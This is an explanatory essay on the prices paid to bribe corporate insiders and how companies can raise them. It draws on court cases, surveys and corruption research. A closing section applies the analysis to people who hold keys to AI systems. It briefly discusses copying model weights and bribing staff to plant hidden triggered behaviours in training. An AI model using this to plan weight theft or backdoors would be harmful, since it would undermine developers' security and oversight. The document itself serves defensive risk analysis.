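The ruling is not a binding precedent, and it applied an old version of the guidelines. Since November 2024, the guideline itself has let judges use the gain when there is a loss that nobody can reasonably determine. That gives judges a number, but the gain may still differ from the loss.

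The court's conclusion also makes economic sense. The $242,000 payment suggests that the Saudis thought Abouammo's help was worth at least that much, and that he was willing to give it for that much or less. Twitter took no part in setting the price, so its loss could have been far larger, if users in the region stopped trusting it, or close to nothing.

### Which bribes come to light

An accepted bribe sets an upper limit on the smallest payment that the insider would have taken, and a refused offer sets a lower limit, at least for that buyer and that job. Court records contain many accepted bribes and very few refused ones, so most of the evidence shows how little was enough for people who said yes.

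Even among insiders who accepted bribes, those whom investigators catch may be unusual. An insider who earns 50 cents a phone has to unlock many phones to make it worthwhile, and AT&T noticed the scheme because of the volume. The agent in Indore allegedly took up to 200 photographs a day. Someone who charged $100,000 for one lookup a year would leave only one log entry a year and probably never appear in a table of known prices.

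Investigators may also find only some of the money, as AT&T's low first estimates suggest. Cash and cryptocurrency can hide payments that a bank transfer would reveal, and an insider under investigation has good reason to understate the payments.

Some biases run the other way. Large bribes are harder to hide than small ones, and a phone shop worker who takes $100 in cash once may never attract attention. Prosecutors and journalists also focus more on large thefts, which raises the ratios in publicly known cases. On balance, the known prices per action are probably lower than the true average because bulk work is cheap and easy to detect, but nobody has a count of undetected cases to check this against.

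### The Tesla employee

One of the few well-documented refusals took place in Nevada in August 2020. An FBI agent described it under oath in the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020). Kriuchkov, a Russian visiting on a tourist visa, got back in touch with a man he had known in 2016. The complaint calls the man's employer "Victim Company A", and news reports identify it as Tesla.

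Kriuchkov took the employee and two companions to Lake Tahoe, paid for everything and tried to stay out of the photographs. On 3 August he and the employee drank at a bar until it closed. Kriuchkov put both their phones at arm's length and offered the employee $500,000 to install malware on the company's network. His group would distract the security staff with a flood of junk traffic, copy the company's data and threaten to publish it unless the company paid a ransom.

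The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* confirms that the employee told the company, which then called the FBI. By 7 August, agents were watching and recording the meetings.

Associated Press' *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021) gives the offer as $1 million, while SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* gives it as $500,000. According to the complaint, the employee reported Kriuchkov after hearing the $500,000 offer, then asked for $1 million in a conversation that the FBI was recording. On 18 August, Kriuchkov said the group had agreed. The $1 million shows how much the buyers were prepared to promise, but the employee was already working with the FBI when he named that figure.

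Kriuchkov's group was much less willing to pay in advance. The employee asked for $50,000 up front, which Kriuchkov thought reasonable, but the group replied that it never paid insiders beforehand. Kriuchkov offered to record a video of himself promising the $1 million, as a kind of contract. The group later agreed to advance roughly $10,000 in bitcoin, then postponed even that because it was busy with another job.

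A promise of $500,000 from an acquaintance in a bar is worth much less than the cash itself, so the employee's refusal doesn't prove that he would have turned down the cash. His motives suggest that he would have. The complaint says he helped the FBI because of patriotism and a sense of obligation to his employer, and that he did not ask for payment or help with immigration.

Kriuchkov also said the group expected a ransom of $4 million, of which the leader would take $2 million and Kriuchkov $250,000. The malware would cost another $250,000. The employee's $1 million was a quarter of the expected ransom. Buyers who negotiate over a single large job may have to give the insider a much larger share than the successful cases suggest.

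To reassure the employee, Kriuchkov claimed that the group had used insiders at several other companies, and that one of them still worked for his employer three and a half years later. He also said the group had never paid anyone as much as $1 million. Kriuchkov had a strong motive to invent these claims, but if they were true, any study of convictions would miss these successful bribes.

Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in March 2021. The court sentenced him to roughly the time he had already spent in jail, after which he faced deportation.

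### The BBC reporter

The other detailed account of a refusal is *'You'll never need to work again'*, by the journalist Tidy. He writes that someone claiming to represent the ransomware gang Medusa messaged him on Signal in July 2025. The recruiter offered him 15% of any ransom for access to his BBC laptop, then raised the share to 25%. The recruiter said the gang could demand tens of millions, so Tidy might receive millions.

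A share of an uncertain ransom is hard to value. The firmest part of the offer was a deposit of 0.5 bitcoin, then worth about $55,000. The gang said it would place the deposit through a criminal forum, and that Tidy would receive at least that much once he handed over his login details. Like the Tesla plotters, the gang ended up promising a quarter of the proceeds. Two offers are too few to set a going rate, but they suggest that thieves expect to pay a substantial share when they need an insider to get into a whole network.

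The recruiter wrongly assumed that Tidy had high-level access to BBC systems. Tidy, a cyber-security correspondent, had consulted a senior editor and was feigning interest for a story. He was never likely to accept, so his case is almost no evidence of what a BBC employee with useful access would have charged.

When Tidy stalled, the gang bombarded his phone with requests to approve a BBC login, hoping he would press "accept" by mistake or to make them stop. If he had, the gang would have got in without paying him. An insider has limited bargaining power if the buyer can try a cheaper way in.

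Both stories became public for unusual reasons. The Tesla employee's report led to a prosecution, and Tidy was looking for something to publish. Most people who receive such a message probably delete it or tell their manager, and the price they turned down is never reported in court or in the news. The Medusa recruiter told Tidy he would "be surprised at the number of employees who would provide us access", but the recruiter was trying to persuade him and had reason to exaggerate.

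### What people say they would accept

Surveys can reach people whom no recruiter has approached. *One in Five Employees Would Sell Their Work Passwords* (Chew, 2016) reported that 20% of surveyed employees would sell their passwords, and that 44% of those, or about 9% of the whole sample, would do it for less than $1,000. Only some of the 20% would have accepted less than $100, although Chew opens by saying that one in five would sell "for the price of a steak dinner".

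The sample was 1,000 office workers at large organisations in the United States, Australia and four European countries (Insurance Journal, 2016). SailPoint, which commissioned the research, sells software for managing employees' access and stood to benefit from a high figure, though that doesn't make the answers false. Respondents also faced no risk of dismissal or prison for saying yes.

A newer British figure comes from Cifas' *A fifth of UK employees admit to ‘moonlighting’ for a competitor* (2025), which says that 13% of employees "admit to sharing company login details for money". Cifas, a not-for-profit fraud prevention service that also sells training, based this on a July 2025 survey of 2,000 people at companies with at least 1,000 employees. The figure is easier to misread because, according to Heaton in *Insider fraud is mostly the people you already hired*, respondents had to say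 whether they *or someone they knew* had done it.

Cifas' *One in eight workers (13%) admit to selling company logins* (2026) repeats the claim in its headline that these workers sold logins themselves, but the definition in its text also includes people who know someone who did, and specifies sales to a former colleague. If one person sold a login and ten colleagues heard about it, all eleven could truthfully say yes. The share of employees who sold a login must be lower than 13%, possibly much lower. Cifas' *What Happens When Fraud Tempts UK Workers?* gives the same result as "An eighth (18%)", which is inconsistent because an eighth is 12.5%.

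Three quarters of the respondents called selling a login completely unjustified. But 81% of the business owners called it justifiable, compared with 13% of the sample overall. The owners' figure may be so high because the survey covered employees of large companies and included very few owners, or because some people clicked through without reading the questions. The survey didn't include a price, so it can't show how much money would change anyone's mind.

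In *Good News and Bad News About Incentives*, Gaia, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked 523 undergraduates (average age 21) about price directly, using a series of imaginary jobs. In one, the student was a nurse's aide earning $30,000 a year, and a friend wanted information about a patient. In another, the student was a doctor earning $200,000.

When imagining themselves as a nurse's aide, 54% of respondents said that no amount would be enough, and 65% said so when imagining themselves as a doctor. Only 8% would have done it for less than $10,000 as an aide, and 3% as a doctor. Among those who named a price as an aide, the median was between $100,000 and $1 million, or more than three years' pay. These prices are far higher than the known prices for customer records, which suggests that criminal cases mostly involve people at the low end of a very wide range. The respondents may also have named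 higher prices because nobody was offering them real money.

An early trial of the questionnaire used 64 medical residents and 32 executives studying for a business degree. Only six of these 96 people named a price, and their demands ranged from $50,000 to $1 billion. Gaia and colleagues suspected that high-status respondents were hiding their real views, and switched to students partly for that reason. They may have been right, but the residents and executives also had careers to lose, as most employees with valuable access do. Students may have answered more candidly, but they are less like those employees.

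The students' imagined circumstances changed their answers more than their imagined salary did. When asked to imagine that their mother needed a $100,000 treatment to survive, 79% said they would sell a politician's medical records for that sum, including 194 who had refused any amount when imagining themselves as a nurse's aide. A person who refuses any price may simply not need the money at the moment.

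### What American spies received

Payments to spies offer a check on the technology cases, because Herbig coded all the publicly known American cases she could find, including people who never received anything. Of those who began spying in 1990 or later, payment information was available for 50:

| Payment | Number of people |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | 4 |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 9 |
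| $100,000 to $999,999 | 3 |
| $1 million or more | 0 |

Most of the 16 people who received money got less than $100,000. Four earlier spies made $1 million or more, among them the CIA officer Aldrich Ames and John Walker, who passed on US Navy secrets for about 20 years. The bribes of $242,000 to a Twitter manager and $428,500 to a call-centre worker were large compared with what most of the 16 received.

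The 34 unpaid cases don't mean that secrets can be had for free. Since 1947, the authorities have caught about half of the unpaid spies before they passed anything on. Many of those arrests interrupted a sale, and nobody knows what the buyer would have paid. Another quarter of the unpaid spies acted from ideology or loyalty to another country and did not seek payment.

Kendall Myers, a US State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years. They worked without pay only because they admired Fidel Castro's revolution. Castro once spent an evening with them, and they received a medal.

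The spy figures also show how long payments can take to surface. A 2008 Defense Department study, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, found that 80% of spies since 1990 had received no payment, and that apparently nobody had since 2000. Around the time it came out, Nathaniel Nicholson was travelling abroad to collect cash from Russian officials for his father, a former CIA officer in prison for espionage. He collected $47,000 before his arrest in January 2009. The FBI was following him, but a researcher using public sources could not have known about the payments.

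### The floor, the spread and the missing average

Insider access can sell for little. One of Defiore's SIM swaps cost roughly $120 and, if the Brazilian police are right, Roque sold his login for $900. An employer cannot safely assume that valuable access is expensive to buy.

The spread in payments is harder to describe because it differs so much between totals and daily rates. The best-paid AT&T worker received about 180 times as much as Defiore, but took bribes for five years, while Defiore took them for three weeks. Per working day, they received about $340 and $155, so much of the difference in their totals reflects how long each scheme lasted. Duration doesn't explain why Abouammo received more per day than either of them. He was paid $242,000 for less than six months' help at Twitter, or about $2,000 per working day.

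The average minimum bribe that employees would accept is unknown, even for phone shop workers, the group with the most cases. To estimate it, a researcher would need to know how many people buyers approached, what they offered, and how many refused. The closest available figure is Ellis Pinsky's guess that about one in ten phone company employees agreed, but it doesn't include the offers.

A buyer who can choose among many employees needs only one who will accept a low bribe, whatever the average employee would demand. Suppose 30 colleagues could open the same record, and each had the same 8% chance as the imaginary nurse's aides of accepting less than $10,000. If their choices were independent, the chance that at least one would accept would be about nine in ten. The buyer would still have to find that person, and anyone who refused could call the police. But if only one employee has the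 access, the buyer has to meet that employee's price, and the cheapest SIM swap on record is little help in guessing that price.

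## What makes an insider more expensive to buy

An employee who takes a bribe might lose the job, go to prison or simply feel like a traitor. The lowest acceptable bribe, B, has to make up for all of that:

B = p(W + J) + M

Here p is the insider's estimate of the chance of getting caught. W is the earnings the insider would lose if caught, and J is the legal penalty expressed in money. M is the amount the insider would want for betraying an employer or a customer even if there were no risk. The formula assumes that the insider keeps the bribe if caught.

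Two hypothetical employees both put p at 10% and have no qualms, so M is zero. One is a support agent who would lose $10,000 in earnings and counts the legal penalty as another $10,000, so the agent would accept $2,000. The other is an engineer who would lose $3 million in future pay and stock and counts the penalty as $2 million, so the engineer would want $500,000. The engineer's price is higher only because the engineer has more to lose.

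A dismissed employee often loses less than a year's salary, because they can find other work. Coinbase's overseas agents earned under $5,000 a year, so one who could soon get a similar job risked perhaps a few hundred dollars in pay. Someone who already plans to leave risks even less. Richard Sherman created false accounts at a phone company before he left it, and they were used to unlock phones for years afterward.

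M varies widely. More than half of the students Gaia and colleagues surveyed said they would not sell a patient's records for any sum. At the other extreme, Kendall Myers spied for Cuba for 30 years without pay, so his M must have been negative. The formula leaves out an urgent need for money, which swayed many of the same students. An emergency loan from the employer might therefore prevent some bribes that a general pay rise would not.

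Running the formula backwards gives a rough idea of how likely a bribed insider thought he was to get caught. Stephen Defiore took $2,325 for three weeks of SIM swaps. If he stood to lose $40,000 in pay, and ignored prison and conscience, the bribe was worth taking only if he put his chance of getting caught below 6%, though he may never have calculated it.

### When the insider loses the bribe too

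One way to deter officials from taking bribes is to pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have more to lose if they are dismissed. The idea goes back to Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974).

Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis (2025), in *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?*, set out a one-year version of the model. An official earns w and could earn v in another job. With probability p, investigators catch the official, who then loses both the job and the bribe b and has to live on v. Taking the bribe is worthwhile only if the gamble pays at least as much as the honest wage:

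pv + (1 − p)(w + b) ≥ w

Rearranging this gives the smallest worthwhile bribe:

b = (w − v) × p/(1 − p)

The wage premium w − v does the work of W. The division by 1 − p is there because the official keeps the bribe only if nobody finds out. Dividing the right-hand side of the first formula by 1 − p in the same way shows what confiscation would add for the two invented employees:

| Chance of getting caught | Agent keeps the bribe | Agent forfeits it | Engineer keeps the bribe | Engineer forfeits it |
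|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | $202 | $50,000 | $50,505 |
| 10% | $2,000 | $2,222 | $500,000 | $555,556 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $2.5 million | $5 million |

Confiscating bribes raises an insider's price only slightly when detection is rare. A judge ordered Abouammo to forfeit $242,000, but an insider who expected a 10% chance of being caught and losing the bribe would want only about 11% more to offset that risk.

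Bris and colleagues then add the buyer, a citizen who wants a permit from the official. As officials' pay rises, they demand larger bribes, and citizens stop paying for permits worth less than the bribe. The result is fewer but larger bribes. The same should happen with SIM swaps. A thief who doesn't know whether the victim has any money would give up at a price that someone who had already found a cryptocurrency millionaire would pay. A government that wants one critic's phone number may not care about the price.

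### Whether higher pay reduces bribery

The best evidence on pay comes from Hong Kong, where an independent commission has investigated corruption since 1974. Bris and colleagues compared 90 government departments over 46 years, using 2,196 prosecutions and 933 convictions of officials, public complaints, and the sums named in the commission's press releases. A pay rise of about 10% in a department was followed one to three years later by 2% fewer prosecutions, 10% to 18% fewer convictions and a 4% to 5% fall in total bribes.

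The departments were all in one city, so the same investigators and courts dealt with them. Some jobs offer more chances to take bribes than others, and the researchers tried to allow for this by counting how often the commission had reviewed each department's procedures. Their data cover only corruption that somebody reported or discovered. Convictions also fell much more than prosecutions, which is odd, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

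The link between pay and corruption broke down around Hong Kong's return to China in 1997. Enforcement did not change, but people had reason to fear that it would, and the link came back once they saw that it hadn't. The formula would predict this because p multiplies W, so a good salary does not deter anyone who expects to get away with it.

Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. In *Corruption and the Rate of Temptation*, Van Rijckeghem and Weder (1997) found less corruption in developing countries that paid their civil servants better, but their tests could not determine which of two explanations was right. Officials who feel fairly paid may not want bribes, which would mean a higher M in the formula. Or officials may fear dismissal, but in that case the level of pay matters less, because the bribes on offer are so much larger than the wages.

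Corruption can also cause low pay, since a corrupt government may have no money for wages or may keep them low on purpose. Most of these comparisons measure perceived corruption, which may differ from how many bribes officials take. Researchers also disagree about which studies found an effect. *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, a World Bank paper, lists Van Rijckeghem and Weder's later article (2001) among the studies that did, while Bris and colleagues list it among those that found none.

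All this research concerns civil servants, but it suggests that a technology company should not rely on pay alone. Suppose a company raises the pay of 1,000 support agents by $10,000 a year each, and a dismissed agent loses one year of the raise. With a 10% chance of detection, the raise adds $1,000 to the lowest acceptable bribe and costs the company $10 million a year. Raising the chance of detection to 30% would instead triple the invented agent's lowest acceptable bribe, from $2,000 to $6,000, and would probably cost much less.

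### A laboratory test of detection

*An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999; journal version 2002) tested whether a small risk of disaster deters people from bribery. Volunteers at the University of Bonn, mostly students, played in pairs for 30 rounds. One player represented a firm and the other a public official, but the instructions never mentioned these roles or used the word "bribe".

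In each round the firm could offer the official up to nine "talers", which the experimenters later exchanged for cash. If the official accepted, the experimenters tripled the amount. The official then chose between an option that gave both players 36 talers and one that gave the firm 56 and the official 30. The official could take the money and still choose the first option, so the firm had to trust the official, much as a buyer has to trust an insider.

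Eighteen pairs played this basic game. Another 18 played a version in which the firm's preferred option also cost each of 16 other participants three talers. Officials chose that option in about 65% of rounds in both versions, so harm to bystanders made no visible difference. The neutral wording may partly explain that result, and losing three talers is a poor proxy for the harm a dissident could suffer.

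A third set of 18 pairs faced the same harm to others plus a risk to themselves. Each time an official accepted a payment, there was a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their winnings and drop out. Average offers fell by about 35%, to 2.9 talers, and officials chose the firm's option in about 44% of rounds. The total risk over 30 rounds was at most 8.6%, and a pair that cooperated throughout could still expect to come out ahead.

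The average offer includes the many rounds in which nobody offered anything, so its fall does not necessarily mean that the price of bribery fell. Because the firm was at risk too, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the firm's fear from that of the official's. It also did not vary the official's basic pay, and losing an evening's winnings is a mild punishment compared with losing a career.

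The players had trouble seeing how small risks add up. Afterwards, the researchers asked them to estimate the total risk over different numbers of rounds. In 24 of the 27 usable sets of answers, most of the errors were underestimates. Insiders who sell many small favours could make the same mistake. If each photograph of a customer's record carried a 0.3% chance of detection, an agent who took 200 in a day would have a 45% chance of getting caught.

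### Reviewing what employees look up

Companies can raise the chance of catching a bribed employee by reviewing their logs and setting alerts for unusual activity. These checks deter only employees who know about them, so a company benefits from telling staff that it monitors activity.

Alerts and random checks both work best against employees who make many improper look-ups. If a reviewer picks one look-up in every hundred at random and asks the employee to justify it, an employee who makes 200 improper look-ups has an 87% chance of having to explain at least one. Abouammo opened the @mujtahidd account on seven days, and someone who made seven improper look-ups would have only a 7% chance.

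For a small number of sensitive accounts, such as those of dissidents or very rich customers, a company could instead require a reason for every look-up and check it against an open complaint or support request. The company would then also need to protect the list of sensitive accounts. A buyer can also make the complaint or request that the employee cites as a reason. Binasaker had complained to Twitter about @HSANATT before Abouammo looked up its owner, and a fraudster could call Coinbase support posing as a customer to give a bribed agent an excuse to open the record.

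A log also can't show that an agent photographed the screen. Banning phones at desks makes that harder if supervisors enforce the ban. The customers suing TaskUs allege that team leaders and operations managers were involved in the scheme, so someone outside the team should do some of the checking.

### Deferred stock, prison and escape

Many technology companies pay employees partly in stock that they receive over several years, and those who leave early forfeit the rest. An employee who is fired for taking a bribe therefore has more to lose than a salary. Becker and Stigler discussed a similar device, a bond that an official would post on taking the job and forfeit for misconduct. The protection shrinks as the employee collects the stock or as the share price falls, and an outsourced support agent is unlikely to have any stock to lose.

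A buyer can also offset W by promising the insider another job. Alzabarah was working for Binasaker's charity within a month of leaving Twitter, so dismissal cost him much less than it would have cost a colleague without such a patron.

Prosecution raises J only for people who expect to end up in court. Abouammo's 42-month sentence might worry an employee with a home and family in the United States, but Alzabarah fled the morning after Twitter's managers confronted him. A company that suspects an insider who could leave the country should probably talk to the police before confronting the employee. Even insiders who stay can get a light penalty, such as the probation the two AT&T workers received.

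### Making each bribe buy less

A buyer pays only if the insider's help is worth more than the bribe plus the buyer's own risk. A company can therefore deter buyers by reducing what any one insider can deliver, even if the bribe an insider would accept stays the same.

Least privilege is the rule that each person gets only the access their job requires. Masking hides part of a record from people who need some access to it. Coinbase's masking left the last four digits of Social Security numbers visible. A safer screen would hide all the digits, let the agent type in the ones the caller gives, and show only whether they match.

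Limits on look-ups slow a thief down. With a limit of 30 customers a shift, the agent in Indore would have needed more than 330 working days, instead of 50, to look up 10,000 customers, leaving far more time for someone to notice. A limit does little to protect a specific customer, because one look-up is enough.

Some actions should need a second person's approval, so that the buyer has to corrupt or deceive that person as well. Jahmil Smith, a shop worker, got past the extra security on Michael Terpin's phone account by himself. A precaution that one worker can override adds very little to the price of a SIM swap.

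Each of these controls also slows honest work. Agents need to see recent transactions to explain a missing transfer, and a customer locked out of an account will not want to wait for a second approval. Buyers also adapt to controls, as Fahd did when AT&T made phones harder to unlock in 2013 and he started paying employees to install malware. Companies that restrict individual actions therefore also need to protect against lasting access.

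### Rewarding people who report an offer

Employees who turn down a bribe usually gain nothing by reporting it. A company could change this by paying a reward to anyone who reports a genuine approach. An employee who took the bribe would give up the reward, so the lowest bribe they would accept would rise by the same amount. A $10,000 reward would raise the invented support agent's price from $2,000 to $12,000, and the company would pay the reward only when someone reported an approach.

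That calculation is optimistic. Two friends could invent a recruitment attempt and split the reward, so the company would have to ask for evidence, such as the recruiter's messages. The harder the reward is to collect, the less it adds to the price of bribing an insider. Employees also have to believe that reporting won't hurt them, and they need someone other than their manager to tell when the manager may be involved.

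Reports also make recruiting riskier. If Ellis Pinsky's guess of one acceptance in ten is right, a recruiter would need about ten approaches for each insider. If each approach had a 5% chance of being reported, all ten would go unreported about 60% of the time. If the chance were 20%, all ten would go unreported only about 11% of the time. A recruiter who hides behind an alias abroad may lose only the alias, but the company would learn which employees and systems someone was after. Kriuchkov met the Tesla employee in person, so the employee's report led to his arrest.

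Coinbase offered its $20 million reward only after the theft. A much smaller reward, advertised to support agents in advance, might have done more to prevent the bribes.

### Peiter Zatko's account of Twitter

Peiter Zatko, the hacker known as "Mudge", led security at Twitter from 2020 until the company fired him in 2022. His complaint to US authorities became public that August, two weeks after the jury convicted Abouammo. If Zatko was right, Twitter still had very weak defences against insiders years after Alzabarah fled.

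He alleged that every engineer could access Twitter's live systems and, through them, a great deal of user data. Engineers made up about half of its roughly 7,000 employees, according to KTVZ's *Twitter is unable to catch and remove foreign agents in its ranks*. Several engineers told him that anyone with this access could work out how to post as any user. Most established companies let engineers test changes on a separate system, but Twitter's engineers worked on the live service.

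When a senator asked whether Twitter would know if an employee with access to its main systems had improperly opened user data, Zatko (2022) answered "In general no" in *Questions for the Record*. He blamed poor logging, too little review of existing logs, and the company's ignorance of what data it held. Fortune (2022) reports that Twitter had no central logs of its engineers' activity. In the formula's terms, an engineer's p would have been close to zero, and a single bribe could have bought access to almost anything.

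Zatko also said that foreign governments had placed people inside the company. According to JURIST's *Whistleblower tells Senate Judiciary Committee that Twitter put ‘profits over security’* (2022), he testified that "at least one agent" of a Chinese intelligence agency was on the payroll. His complaint, quoted by The Wire, claimed that India's government had forced Twitter to hire its agents. Unlike the case against Abouammo, these allegations have not been tested in court.

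Twitter replied that Zatko's "allegations and opportunistic timing" seemed designed to attract attention and harm the company, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Twitter also said that security and privacy had long been priorities. Zatko had lost his job and may have resented it, but he had also seen the systems he described up close.

The Saudi case supports part of Zatko's account. He said that Twitter usually learned of foreign infiltration from outsiders or by accident, as it apparently did with Alzabarah. Twitter did log each use of Profile Viewer, but Zatko allowed for such exceptions. A company can keep good logs of one support tool and still not know what engineers do when they access the databases directly.

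An insider could be useful to a foreign government even without opening any user's data. Zatko pointed out that an agent at almost any level could report that Twitter rarely detected intruders, or say whether threats against its local staff were influencing executives. Least privilege does little to prevent this, because employees learn such things through their ordinary work.

### What companies and regulators changed

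The clearest rule on staff access at Twitter came from an advertising settlement. In May 2022, Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million civil penalty for targeting ads with phone numbers and email addresses it had collected for security, the Justice Department announced. The accompanying order also required Twitter to limit employees' access to users' personal data, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator. The settlement came three months before Zatko's complaint became public, so it was not a response to his claims.

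On 15 May 2026 the company, now called X, asked the FTC to cancel or change that order (Budington, *EFF and Allies*, 2026). Budington was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the request. X argues that the terms were "imposed on a company that no longer exists" (MediaPost, *Musk To FTC*, 2026). In July three senators urged the FTC to refuse (MediaPost, *Senators Urge FTC To Reject Musk Bid To Cancel Ad-Targeting Snafu Order*, 2026). New owners and a new name do not make users' private messages less valuable to a foreign government, so this part of the order still has a purpose.

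In Zatko's experience, one-off fines did little to change Twitter, because executives and investors could treat them as exceptions. He thought the company responded better to the threat of lasting penalties, such as fines set as a share of revenue or a ban from a market until it fixed the problem. He also wanted regulators to demand data they could check and to use auditors the company had not hired. By his account, Twitter had answered earlier FTC questions with technically true but unrepresentative examples.

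The cost of the breach gave Coinbase a strong financial reason to act, and it tightened its monitoring and moved some support jobs to its own staff without waiting for such an order. Those changes should raise p, and probably W.

Other companies may have less reason to make their insiders expensive to buy. Nobody has established that Twitter lost any money through Abouammo's look-ups, and the people most at risk were critics of the Saudi government. AT&T avoided liability for Smith's conduct, though it still faced a claim from Terpin. If most of the harm falls on users, a company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on this protection.

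### The costs of surveillance and suspicion

Monitoring mostly flags innocent people, because few employees take bribes. Suppose five of a company's 10,000 employees have taken bribes, and an alert system catches four of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 104 people, about 100 of them innocent. If managers treat an alert as proof, they will punish many honest employees for each corrupt one. If they investigate properly, they need enough staff to look into every alert, and those investigators will have wide access that a buyer might want.

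Heavy surveillance can also lower M. An employer that records every keystroke and treats a long break as suspicious may create some of the resentment that recruiters look for. Checking how employees use sensitive records is easier to justify than watching everything they do, and it produces fewer irrelevant alerts.

Suspecting employees because of their nationality would be a poor substitute. The recruiter probably chose Alzabarah partly because he was a Saudi citizen. But Binasaker started with Abouammo, a US citizen who, by his own account, made the introduction, and a company that watched only its Saudi staff would have missed him. In most companies, nearly everyone singled out by such a policy would be innocent, and in the United States the policy could also be illegal discrimination.

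It could also make the company less safe. Employees with relatives in an authoritarian country may be the first to receive a threat or an odd request from its officials, and some will have left that country because they oppose its government. They are less likely to tell their employer about an approach if reporting it could cost them a promotion or their access. An innocent colleague on a company-sponsored work visa like Alzabarah's might have been afraid to report a call from a royal aide.

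## Whether these prices apply to people with keys to AI systems

As of early December 2026, there is no public case of anyone bribing an AI keyholder to copy a model's weights, tamper with its training, approve its release or keep it running. In the closest cases, prosecutors have accused engineers at AI and chip companies of taking secrets or covertly recording meetings, but the published accusations do not include a cash bribe. Any estimate of a keyholder's price therefore has to start with what insiders in other jobs received and adjust for the differences.

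### What a keyholder could sell

AI companies rarely publish who holds which powers, so the jobs in this table are likely examples:

| Power | Who might hold it | What a buyer would gain | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | Engineers who run training or the servers that answer users; cloud administrators | A working copy, free of the owner's monitoring | A very large transfer of data |
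| Change the training | Researchers, engineers who prepare data, code reviewers | A hidden behaviour to trigger later, or a weaker rival product | Odd test results, if anyone runs the right test |
| Approve a release | Executives, heads of safety teams | An early launch, or a delay that helps a competitor | Colleagues who object to the decision |
| Stop or correct a system | On-call engineers, security staff, executives | More time to misuse the system, or an outage at a chosen moment | An outage, or a suspiciously slow response |

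Model weights are too large to copy by photographing a screen, the method allegedly used in Indore. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte. If a screen shows 5,000 characters, an insider would need at least 200 million photographs to copy it. The insider would instead have to carry the file out on a drive or send it over a network, which would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second.

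However, a training method may fit on a few pages, which an insider can photograph or remember. A buyer with enough computing power might even prefer the method to a stolen model, which newer models soon overtake.

A bribed approval of a model's release can look exactly like a sincere one, because honest people disagree about whether a model is ready. The company would probably need to find the payment to prove bribery.

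AI companies also employ people who can open users' conversations to answer complaints or investigate abuse. These employees don't hold keys to the AI systems, but their work closely resembles Abouammo's at Twitter, and the known prices probably apply to them with little change. A government that wanted a critic's email address would presumably also want to read the critic's chatbot conversations.

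### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan was not authorized to use the room.

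If the accusation is true, he was an insider who lacked the access he wanted and used his presence in the building to get around that. Prosecutors say he asked one of OpenAI's AI agents which meeting rooms executives used and where they met outside partners, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026). They also say he used his wife's ChatGPT account to research how to build the recorder. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

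Alfozan's base salary was $385,000. Prosecutors described WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 in which a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit him for a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 the royal wrote that the kingdom needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors took as agreement. Asked when he planned to leave OpenAI, he said he would wait until the shares the company had promised him vested.

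Trying to hire an engineer is legal, and waiting for stock to vest is ordinary in the technology industry. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reported after the October hearing that prosecutors had not said what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings. The messages, as reported, contain a job offer but no request to record anyone and no payment for doing so.

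Deferred stock is an imperfect defence against bribery. Unvested shares give an employee more to lose, but they can also keep someone at the company who has already decided to work elsewhere. Once the shares vest, that employee has much less reason to fear dismissal, and the recruiter may know the vesting date.

#### The disputed journey

Prosecutors said Alfozan had been "mere days" from fleeing, citing his one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. His lawyers replied that he had bought tickets for the family more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and that the couple planned to spend his roughly two-month paternity leave there. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview in November. "His plan was always to return to the Bay Area," the lawyers wrote, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to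 fly* (2026). One of the lawyers told Forlini (2026), in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, that the arrest was a surprise and that Alfozan was proud to work at OpenAI.

His wife and baby son left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors said a Saudi military official had booked and paid for. The defence says the official is her brother-in-law, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on *The Wall Street Journal*. She reportedly told the FBI that her visa was expiring, while his lawyers said it was valid until 2033. She could have meant her permitted stay, since a visitor's visa can last for years while each stay is limited to months.

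The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay all of Alfozan's bail. "Even if I set it at $10 million?" Judge Alex Tse asked, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The offer is weak evidence of spying, because a consulate may help a citizen who has done nothing for his government. But it shows how easily a state could pay a sum that would ruin most employees. An insider who expects such help will see the legal penalty as smaller, so they will accept a smaller bribe.

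#### What the November filings added

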